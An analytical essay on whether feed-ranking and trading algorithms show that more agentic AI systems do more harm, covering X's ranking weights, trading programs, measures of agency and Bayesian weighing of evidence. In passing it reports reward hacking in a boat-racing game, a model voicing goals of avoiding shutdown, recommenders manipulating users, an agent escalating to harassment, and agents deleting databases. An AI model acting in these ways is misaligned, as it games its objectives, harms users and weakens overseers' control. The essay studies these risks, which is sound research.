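# Recommender and Trading Algorithms as Evidence of Harm from Agentic Systems

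## How feed rankers and trading algorithms work

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show to a particular person. On a social media platform, its central part is the feed ranker, which scores candidate posts or videos and decides which of them a user sees first. Trading algorithms are programs that send orders to buy or sell shares, currencies and other assets, using rules to set the time, price and size of each order. Both now operate on a very large scale. Billions of people use platforms that rank posts by algorithm, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Finance reached this scale earlier. Gensler (2010), then head of the US futures regulator, said in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* that 88 percent of futures and options trading on the Chicago Mercantile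 Exchange was electronic.

Some writers on AI risk cite feed rankers and trading algorithms as proof that goal-directed software already does harm, and they expect the harm to grow as systems gain agency. Agency is a matter of degree and combines four traits: pursuing a goal, doing so over time, using methods nobody specified, and acting without a human in between. Critics answer that people gave these systems bad goals and then did not monitor them.

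### The feed ranker, step by step

Stray and colleagues explain that platforms choose what to show largely by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of how this works because it publishes code for its "For You" feed. The release includes the weights, the numbers that set how much each kind of reaction counts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, a repost of an August 2026 TechCrunch report. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs exactly this code, but it is a good guide to the design.

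When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. According to X (2026), some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across the whole platform. For that search, one model turns the user's profile and history into a list of numbers, a second turns each post into a list of the same length, and the software keeps the posts whose lists line up best with the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked or muted account. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer traced the August code with the help of an AI model, puts the number of candidates at a few thousand per request, of which 50 survive the ranking and 35 reach the screen.

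Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's past behavior and a candidate post and predicts the probability of each reaction the user might have. On X, these reactions include likes, replies, reposts, clicks, mutes, blocks and reports. The company says it has removed every feature its engineers designed by hand, so the model learns from engagement histories what makes a post relevant. The model scores each post independently of the others in the batch.

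A weighted sum then turns the probabilities into a single number. For a user *u* and a post *p*:

Score(*u*, *p*) = *w*₁ × P₁(*u*, *p*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*u*, *p*) + … + *w*ₙ × Pₙ(*u*, *p*)

Here Pᵢ is the predicted probability that the user responds to the post with reaction *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that reaction. Weights are positive for reactions that X counts as good and negative for mutes, blocks and reports. The formula is older than the present model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the same weighting of probabilities in code that the company released when it was still Twitter.

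The model learns the probabilities from data, while people write the weights as constants in a configuration file. The weighted sum is the ranker's objective, the quantity its designers built it to increase.

Two invented posts illustrate the arithmetic: a photo of a neighbor's garden and an angry complaint about parking permits. The example uses real weights, which Social Media Today, a trade publication, took in August 2026 from a Business Insider reporter's reading of X's source code. The probabilities are made up, and the example includes only four of the possible reactions.

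| Reaction | Weight | Garden photo: probability | Garden photo: points | Parking complaint: probability | Parking complaint: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.08 | 0.400 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.001 | −0.234 |
| **Score** | | | **0.147** | | **0.221** |

The complaint ranks above the photo because of the weight on replies, although this user is four times as likely to like the photo as the complaint and ten times as likely to report the complaint as the photo. If someone at X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the photo would score 0.107 and the complaint −0.099, and the order would flip with no change to the model or its predictions. A small change in a prediction can also flip the order. At the original weights, raising the complaint's report probability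 from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers its score to −0.013.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react to a post. The formula doesn't count reactions the post has already had. Readers of the code have often missed this, dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny, and only a large negative weight lets them affect the ranking. The size of a weight therefore doesn't directly measure how much X values a reaction.

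The software then adjusts the summed scores. According to the same blog post, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 percent, while most posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent. If the parking complaint came from an account the user did not follow, its score would fall to 0.166, still higher than the photo's. The software also spaces out similar posts. It then sorts the remaining posts, removes those that break the platform's rules, and shows the result.

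The system logs what the user does next. X lists logging among its pipeline's background tasks but does not describe how it retrains the model. Engineers generally train the next version on the accumulated record of who saw what and how they reacted. People can react only to posts they have seen, so each version of the model learns from data that earlier versions helped select. If angry posts draw replies and replies raise a post's ranking, more people see angry posts and the log records more reactions to them. Authors who track how their posts perform may also change what they post.

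Staff also change the weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, lists four changes to the weight for "not interested" between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick puts the weight for a like at 0.708 by the end of that period. This is one person's reading, and Mick says the public code is missing at least one switch in the ranking, but it is consistent with people retuning the system's goal every few weeks.

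### Three kinds of trading program

An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset on an exchange, sorted by price. Liquidity is how easily someone can trade a given amount without moving the price much. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. A stock index future settles in cash based on the value of an index such as the S&P 500, so an investor can insure a whole portfolio with one trade.

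Suppose an order book holds 500 shares for sale at $10.00 and another 500 at $10.05. Someone who buys 800 at once pays $10.00 for the first 500 and $10.05 for the other 300. Larger orders get worse prices, especially when few shares are for sale, so large investors have long split their trades into smaller ones.

An **execution algorithm** automatically fills an order that a person or another program has already decided to place. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements report on currency markets, gives the example of a $100 million "parent" order that the algorithm splits into 100 "child" orders of $1 million each and sends out over time.

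Gensler describes an investor choosing a few settings from a drop-down menu: the period over which to trade, the largest share of market volume the order may make up, and how much of the order other traders can see. The investor clicks "OK" and the program starts sending orders, often with no further human involvement. An order might be to sell 10,000 shares at 10 percent of market volume. If the market trades 2,000 shares a minute, the program sells 200 a minute and finishes in 50 minutes. If volume rises tenfold, it sells 2,000 a minute and finishes in five. Traders tie orders to volume because a busy market can usually absorb more, but the rule does not adjust for price unless the investor adds a price limit. BIS calls the choice of settings a trilemma because a user cannot at once minimize the effect on the price, minimize the risk that the price moves during the wait, and be certain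 of completing the trade.

An **order router** decides where each order goes, because the same share trades in many places at once. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the US stock market regulator, reports that the New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1 percent of the volume in its listed shares in January 2005 but 25.1 percent in October 2009. By September 2009, no exchange had as much as a fifth of US share trading. About a quarter took place out of public view, inside more than 200 brokerage firms and in some 32 "dark pools", which do not display their best prices to the public.

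A router compares prices and divides the order among venues. To buy 1,000 shares, it might send 300 to one exchange and 500 to another, both at $10.00, and the last 200 to a third at $10.01. It also tracks how many shares it has bought so that it stops at 1,000. Routers can be set to trade more or less aggressively. In Virtu's *Frontier Execution Algos*, a trading firm's product guide, the "aggressive" setting sweeps public and hidden venues up to a price limit, while the "neutral" setting tries to trade at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices and leaves any remainder waiting at that price.

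A **high-frequency market maker** trades for its owner's profit. It keeps an offer to buy and an offer to sell open at the same time, say at $10.00 and $10.01, and earns the one-cent difference when other traders accept both. Many exchanges also pay a small rebate for each standing offer that another trader accepts. One cent on 100 shares is a dollar, so the business depends on speed and many trades. The SEC reported that some exchanges had cut their average response time below a thousandth of a second, and that many let firms place their servers next to the exchange's to save more time.

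The danger for a market maker is a one-sided market. If everyone sells to it, it ends up holding shares whose price is falling. Market-making programs therefore try to bring their holdings back toward zero, as BIS notes, by selling what they have bought or changing their quotes. They can also withdraw from the market. The SEC observes that these firms often cancel a very high percentage of their orders. In ordinary conditions, they do this to keep their prices current, but it also means that offers in the order book may suddenly disappear and that liquidity can shrink faster than trading volume suggests.

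One sale by a pension fund can involve all three programs: an execution algorithm splits the order, a router places the pieces, and market makers buy many of them and look for someone to sell to. Each program responds to prices and volumes that the others help to produce. BIS concludes that execution algorithms help markets work in normal conditions, but that there is still a risk of self-reinforcing loops setting off a sharp price move.

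### Learning by trial and reward

The programs described so far either follow rules or predict and sort. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, often over a sequence of decisions. At each step the system takes in a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one video would hold a viewer for four minutes, after which the viewer leaves, and another would hold the same viewer for three minutes and lead to five more minutes on the next video. A ranker that sorts videos by predicted watch time puts the first on top. With γ at 0.9, a system that has learned the value of the whole sequence puts the second on top, because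 its value is 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, compared with 4 for the first. Engineers at some platforms have built recommenders that work this way. Judging by *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the closest thing in X's August code is an optional mode, off by default, that tries out posts by little-known authors according to an estimate of how often people will like them. This mode does not take into account any rewards beyond the next like.

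## State the claim so that a case can count for or against it

A feed ranker or a trading program can count as evidence about agency only once we have defined agency and the harm it is expected to cause. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) do both in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They argue that software causes distinct harms as it becomes more agentic, and they name recommenders trained by reinforcement learning as a particular concern.

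Chan and colleagues list harms they expect and give reasons for expecting them, but they do not measure whether more agentic systems have so far done more harm than less agentic ones. They leave that to later research, and write that metrics for agency would make it easier to study when agency causes harm and when the two merely occur together.

### Four traits of an agentic system

The four traits that make up agency come from Chan and colleagues, who write that they increase it particularly in combination:

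- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that people give it without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

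Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the links, reads the papers and writes up the result. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself, so the person no longer chooses which papers are relevant.

Autonomy alone does not make a system agentic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, and Chan and colleagues conclude that such robots "do not have agency". Since they treat agency as a matter of degree, "very little agency" would be a better description.

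None of this concerns consciousness or moral responsibility. Chan and colleagues compare people and software to an employer and an employee, who works toward the employer's goals but chooses many of the means. An employer can still be liable for negligent hiring. The fact that people chose a feed ranker's goals and profited from it does not count against Chan and colleagues' view, because they agree that those people are responsible.

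The word "goal" is also disputed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, some participants objected to the idea of an AI pursuing its own goals. One attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model. Another was willing to call something an AI's goal even if it was only a subtask the system had set itself to achieve what a person wanted. The definition of goal-directedness above avoids this dispute because it depends only on how the system behaves.

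Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from mistakes or bugs. They are concerned with systems that work and reach their goals by means that nobody foresaw. A trading program that loses money because an engineer installed the wrong code may be a serious failure, but it is not an example of this.

### The harms and the existing systems

The most important harms from feeds and markets are those Chan and colleagues call systemic and delayed. A systemic harm is embedded throughout a society, and a delayed harm appears some time after its cause. Low-stakes decisions can produce both. A single recommendation or price may do no noticeable damage, but millions of them add up to damage that is large and hard to reverse.

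Chan and colleagues give two main examples from existing systems. One is a rent-setting algorithm that, according to recent evidence, "might have significantly contributed" to higher rents across the United States. The other is social media, which researchers suspect of worsening mental health, political polarization and the spread of false news. Chan and colleagues write that there is "evidence on both sides" for many of these effects, and they base their concern on the size of the platforms.

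They then concede that many of these harms do not involve algorithms trained to act over long periods, which weakens social media as evidence for their thesis. If an ordinary feed ranker has polarized its users, it has done so with little of the fourth trait. Their additional worry about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning comes from theoretical work, which suggests that such systems have an incentive to change what users want or believe. Companies including Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed such recommenders, but how to measure the problem in a live product was still an open question.

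Other parts of the paper come closer to showing agency, though in artificial settings. A system trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing video game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. Chan and colleagues link reward hacking to goal-directedness in particular. They also cite a study in which further training with reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth and avoiding shutdown, but they warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

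The paper also contains cases that count against the thesis, although it does not present them as such. Google and DeepMind have used reinforcement learning to control the cooling of data centers, and Amazon has applied it to its supply chain. These systems pursue a measurable objective by means that nobody specified, and Chan and colleagues report no harm from them. A fair test of the thesis has to include these systems, even though the lack of reported harm doesn't show that they are harmless.

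### How trading and recommenders joined the argument

Chan and colleagues mention finance in passing but describe no trading algorithm. The trading example comes from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), published the same month, which sorts the large-scale risks of AI by who is accountable for them. One of its categories is "diffusion of responsibility", where harm comes from technology that no single group controls. The real example given for this category is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell steeply and recovered that afternoon. *TASRA* attributes the crash to interactions among trading algorithms from many companies.

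Alan Chan, the lead author of the 2023 paper on agentic systems, also co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Its section on "destabilising dynamics" includes the Flash Crash as Case Study 10. The term refers to feedback loops and other unstable behavior among systems that respond to each other. According to the case study, later research found that high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances. Hammond and colleagues also stress that competition pushes firms toward programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, who then have little time to react when something goes wrong.

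Two other papers from 2025 use the same event for different purposes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* adapts the case study and adds that algorithms, "not AI agents", carried out the exploitation, and that AI agents would probably have more flexible ways of doing the same thing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control, because markets took years to hand trading over to machines and then collapsed in minutes.

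The Flash Crash entered this literature mainly as evidence about how programs interact, which is a reasonable use of it. But if many simple programs can produce a crash together, the crash does not show that making any one of them more agentic would make that program more harmful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* predicts that it would, but the events of 2010 cannot confirm a prediction about future agents.

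Recommenders have been part of the argument for longer, mostly through the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that an algorithm built to maximize clicks does best by making its users more predictable. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the blogger zachfreitasgroff (2021) called this a "bold and surprising claim" and asked what supported it.

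In the written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell says that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggest that recommenders learn to manipulate users. Russell appeals to common sense for the further claim that people with extreme views are easier to predict, and adds that secrecy at the platforms had made large-scale experiments impossible. Other parts of the testimony omit these hedges. So does Russell's spoken opening statement, *AI Regulation* (2023), which presents manipulation and polarization as things that social media algorithms had learned to do, so anyone who quotes this shorter version is presenting a hypothesis as a result.

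Russell's example illustrates what he calls the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that its makers specified badly, so it too is about something other than agency. He describes recommenders as "very simple algorithms" and says that more intelligent systems could go further by resisting interference, acquiring resources and deceiving people. In his account, the bad objective causes the harm and greater ability makes it worse.

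Critch and Russell use invented stories about products that learn from engagement, rather than a deployed recommender. In one, an email assistant gets more positive feedback when it makes its users nervous about other people, so it gradually teaches them to be secretive and easily offended. Critch and Russell call a related strategy "racketeering", in which a system creates problems for users that make them rely on it more. The stories explain clearly how such a failure could happen, but because they are fiction, they cannot show that it has happened.

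### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A writer who says that recommenders and trading algorithms are evidence of harm from agentic systems could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that recommender and trading algorithms do harm. One well-established case is enough to support it, and it would be true even if agency had nothing to do with the harm. Careful studies in which switching the system off improved nothing would count against it.

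A stronger claim is that systems with more agency do more harm. No single case can support this, because it describes a relationship across systems. Testing it requires grading several systems by agency, including harmless ones, and checking whether the more agentic ones do more harm. Even then, the relationship might have another cause, such as scale, because companies may give their most agentic software the largest budgets and the most users.

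The strongest claim is that agency adds harm when the objective is held fixed. One test would compare two feed rankers that both maximize watch time for similar users under the same rules. One sorts videos by how long the viewer is likely to watch each one, and the other plans a whole evening's viewing. More harm from the planner would support the claim, while equal or less harm would count against it.

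The strongest claim is the one that matters for a decision about agency. Someone choosing whether to let a system plan further ahead, or act without approval, needs to know what that change alone will do.

Writers often switch between these claims without saying so. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write that their analysis "reveals" that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. They define five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code. They collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, identified the values at stake, such as safety and privacy, and judged how each would fare as autonomy rose. Their argument is reasoned, and they find that for some values the benefits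 grow alongside the risks, but they did not count harms at each level. Five months later, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) repeated the relationship as something that "was observed".

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that agency "isn't inherently risky" but becomes dangerous when combined with other capabilities, such as deception or a system's awareness that it is being tested. Both harmless and harmful agentic systems are consistent with this view. It could still be right, but a case can test it only if someone first says which combination should produce harm.

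### The rival explanations

Harm attributed to agency may instead come from a bad objective, weak oversight, or the interaction of many actors. All of these explanations can look plausible in a single harmful event. We can separate them by asking what each predicts when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

| Explanation | What to change | What to hold fixed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
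| Agency | How far the system plans, how freely it chooses its means, or whether a person approves its actions | Objective, outside checks, other actors | Less agency, less harm |
| Bad objective | The quantity the system increases | Planning, choice of means, human approval | A better objective reduces harm, even in a highly agentic system |
| Weak oversight | Monitoring, limits and the power to halt the system | The system and its objective | Closer oversight reduces harm from the same software |
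| Interaction | The number, speed or similarity of the actors | The design of each program | A program that does harm in a crowd does little alone |

The objective is the easiest of these to change in a feed, because it only requires changing the weight on replies. If angry posts then no longer rank at the top and users are better off, the old objective was at least part of the problem.

Critch and Russell classify weak oversight as "willful indifference", in which a company lets harm continue because its strategy is profitable. In their invented example, a company's automated tests show that it can gain users by causing them problems. Employees complain and outside auditors find the system too opaque to judge, but nothing changes. The same software would do less damage at a company that measured the software's effects on users and acted on the results. Russell's testimony also relies on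 weak oversight as an explanation, since it describes recommenders as largely unregulated.

The interaction explanation fits markets naturally. Hammond and colleagues point out that programs can together destabilize a market, for instance by all selling at once because they follow similar strategies and respond to the same signals. This can happen without any program having a long-term plan. Interaction can also cause problems in social media feeds. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that people blame either the algorithm or human behavior for problems that result from both. Designers, users and the people who post all adapt to what spreads, and their adaptation contributes to these problems. For example, a politician may become ruder because rude posts get attention.

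The system may also have simply been bad at its job. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that in some risks the critical feature is the agents' incompetence or vulnerability, not their objectives. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents involving present-day AI agents, finds that the more severe harms, such as deleted databases, may be better explained by misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences than by the covert pursuit of a goal. If incompetence is the explanation, a more capable system with the same freedom should do less harm.

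Intuition is a poor guide to which explanation is right. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money for its user, and to rate each party's causal role from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, participants rated the AI 79.5 on average and the user 50.9. When the user had also ordered the hacking, the AI's average rating was 62.2 and the user's was 82. Ratings did not differ significantly when the AI also chose the goal. In another experiment that swapped the roles, participants judged the human more causal than the AI even when both had performed the same action.

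These ratings may be a sensible basis for blame, but they don't show whether the loss would have been smaller with a less agentic system. A story in which software picks the means will tend to sound like a story about agency either way.

### Where the explanations overlap

The table makes the explanations look more separate than they are. Goal-directedness is one of the four traits of agency, and a system needs that trait to pursue a bad objective. Some harms therefore require both agency and a bad objective. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent discovers that making customers feel guilty works, and it escalates to harassment. The instruction left out something the company presumably cared about, and the agent had the freedom to find a method that exploited the omission.

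Russell's click-maximizing recommender has the same structure. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) models it as a system that tries to increase clicks over a period in which its choices can change the user's opinions. The proposed repair is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing those opinions, provided the predictions leave the changes out. It can still look just as far ahead as before, so this supports the bad-objective explanation. But in the same model, the original objective gives the system a reason to change opinions only if it benefits from the changes later.

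An invented example shows what follows for the arithmetic of blame. Suppose that researchers could measure harm in units and compare four versions of a system:

| | Less agentic | More agentic |
|---|---|---|
| **Good objective** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bad objective** | 3 | 9 |

The worst version does 8 units more harm than a less agentic system with a good objective. Repairing its objective would remove all 8, and reducing its agency would remove 6. These add up to 14, so it makes no sense to divide the 8 units into a share for each cause. The bad objective alone adds 2 units, agency alone adds none, and the other 6 appear only when the two occur together.

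The strongest claim then holds only for systems with the bad objective, so a case can support it only for the kind of objective its system had. It also helps to leave goal-directedness out of the comparison and vary the other three traits, since changing how strongly a system pursues an objective may amount to changing the objective.

Directness of impact similarly overlaps with oversight. Requiring a person to approve every order makes a trading program both less agentic and more closely supervised. A better test of oversight would let the program keep making individual decisions and vary other controls, such as an automatic halt when prices move too far or an audit of the results.

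### How much one case can settle

Probability theory gives a way to judge how much a case should change someone's mind. What matters is how much more strongly one explanation predicted the case than the other did:

odds after the case = odds before the case × (probability of the case if explanation A is right ÷ probability of the case if explanation B is right)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A is the view that agency adds harm when the objective is held fixed, and B is the view that the objective causes the harm at any level of agency. In this simplified example, A and B are the only two candidates, and someone starts by giving each a 50 percent probability.

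If a feed ranked for engagement is found to have harmed its users, and this was 80 percent likely under A and 70 percent likely under B, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. The odds of A rise from 1 to 1.14, and its probability rises from 50 percent to about 53 percent. Even if the harm is serious and thoroughly documented, it is weak evidence for A because it was likely under both explanations.

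A comparison can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose researchers run two feeds with the same objective and find that the one with more planning does more harm. If that result had an 80 percent chance under A and a 20 percent chance under B, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the probability of A rises from 50 to 80 percent.

With the same numbers, if the single feed had turned out harmless, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.3 and the probability of A would have fallen to 40 percent. If the comparison had found no extra harm from planning, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.8 and the probability would have fallen to 20 percent. The comparison is informative because a negative result would count more heavily against the claim.

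| Evidence | Chance if A is right | Chance if B is right | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement feed does harm | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% |
| One engagement feed does no harm | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
| With the same objective, more planning does more harm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| With the same objective, more planning adds no harm | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |

Nobody knows these probabilities, and people who disagree about AI risk will choose different values. Writing them down is still useful because anyone who cites a case must then say how likely the same harm would have been if the system had not been agentic.

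How a writer finds cases also affects the likelihood ratio. Someone who searches for algorithms that have done harm will find some whether A or B is right, and will never come across the data center cooling systems. Finding another harmful algorithm this way therefore has a ratio close to 1.

Weak cases can add up if they are independent. Five of them, each with a ratio of 1.14, would raise the probability of A from 50 percent to about 66 percent, and it would take eleven to pass the 80 percent that one good comparison reaches. Four papers that cite the Flash Crash count as one case because they all describe the same event.

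## Grade how much agency a system had

To find out whether more agentic systems do more harm, a researcher has to grade each system's agency before looking at the harm it did. A grader who knows that a program lost a lot of money will be tempted to read planning into its behavior. The grader should use only evidence that existed the day before the event, such as the code, the training method, the settings and the rules on human approval. Ideally, a second person grades the same evidence without knowing the outcome.

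### Choose the unit

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room gets cold, making the room colder. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Likewise, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the finished program, which no longer learns, generally fails the paper's test, but the program and its training process together pass.

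The grade depends on what the grader counts as the system. For feeds and trading, that could be a single program, such as one version of a ranking model. It could also be a firm's whole system, including the staff who set the weights and the managers who define success, or an entire platform or market with its users.

A larger unit usually gets a higher grade because it contains more people, who plan ahead and pursue goals. A firm may have a five-year plan while its software optimizes only for the next click, so a high grade for the firm is weak evidence of agency in the software.

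A whole market is hard to grade. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of two mice racing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the work needed to calculate it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A market has thousands of participants and no common objective. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nevertheless treats people, software agents and their environment as one agentic system. That may help in studying how the whole behaves, but in grading agency it would count interaction as agency, when interaction is one of the rival explanations for the harm.

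A practical rule is to grade the smallest unit that contains the part someone might change. If the decision is how far ahead a feed ranker should plan, that unit includes the ranking program and its automatic training but not the staff. The grader should write down this boundary and use the same one for every system compared.

### Score the four traits

The table below turns the four traits from Chan and colleagues into a scale. They don't divide the traits into levels, so the levels here are a working proposal.

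| Trait | Low | Medium | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People wrote a rule for each action | People fixed the possible actions, and the program learned how to choose among them | The program can find methods that nobody listed | Source code; how much of the behavior comes from training |
| Directness of impact | A person approves each action | A person approves some actions, or the program acts alone in a closed setting | The program acts alone on people, markets or other open systems | Approval steps; access limits; records of people overriding the program |
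| Goal-directedness | The program carries out fixed steps, and no measurable target guides them | A measurable target guides some choices | Nearly every choice is the one that scores best on a measurable target | Training objective; scoring formula; tests under changed conditions |
| Long-term planning | Each decision stands alone | The program takes a few later steps into account, or predicts results some days ahead | The program chooses long sequences of actions for a later payoff | Training method; the weight on later rewards; the period over which rewards count |

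If the evidence for a trait is missing, the score should be "unknown" rather than "medium".

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) have already graded software this way. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, they read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making AI agents. Three raters scored each application lower, middle or higher on five attributes, including the actions it could take and how often it consulted a person. The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to spot in a review.

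Careful raters can therefore disagree even when they can read the code, and a study that relies on a single grader should say so. Cihon and colleagues also warn that reading code does not reveal feedback loops. Feeds and markets contain many of these loops, so a grader needs records of how the system ran as well as its code.

Adding the four scores together would treat a step up in planning as equal to a step up in directness, and nobody has shown that they are equal. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) avoid this problem by giving each system a profile of its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They profile systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars.

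Profiles still let us call one system more agentic than another if it scores at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. A travel assistant that plans a whole trip but waits for approval before each booking scores high on planning and low on directness. A program that places single bets without approval may score low on planning and high on directness, in which case the two can't be ranked. The most useful pair of systems for testing the effect of agency differs in only one trait.

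### Two formal tests

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can explain the same object by describing its mechanism or by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is worth taking when it predicts behavior better or more simply than describing the mechanism does. It helps little in explaining a falling stone, because saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't account for the curve of its path.

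Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A "device" in their sense follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an "agent" acts to achieve a goal. If both are equally likely at the start, then:

P(agent, given the behavior) = P(behavior, if an agent) ÷ [P(behavior, if an agent) + P(behavior, if a device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds that it was a device were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to one. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

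Whether a system looks like an agent depends on which explanations the observer allows. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. It looked like an agent if the observer allowed for a change of goal, and like a device if not.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly may look as if it were trying to stop the water. Their test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it fails the test.

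A mouse in the middle of three squares illustrates the test. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90 percent probability and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time instead, the two probabilities swap. The mouse passes the test only if it learns of the change and starts going left.

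This is closer to what a grader needs, because it separates pursuing a result from producing it by accident. But it requires an experiment, or at least enough knowledge of the system to predict the outcome of one. The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving one out can change which parts of a system appear to make decisions.

### Newer measures of goal-directedness

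Research since 2024 has mostly tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, which covers one of the four traits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare two predictions of a system's behavior: one assumes that it is pursuing a given goal with some degree of skill, and the other is a random guess. For a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, the score is:

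0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, which is a useful check on implausible claims about a program's goals.

The maximum score rises with the number of options and decisions. It is ln 2, or 0.69, for one choice between two directions, and ln 50, or 3.91, for one choice among 50 posts, so raw scores from systems of different sizes are not comparable. The calculation also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so an outsider could not do it from a log of past feeds.

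Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the system's abilities allow − random result)

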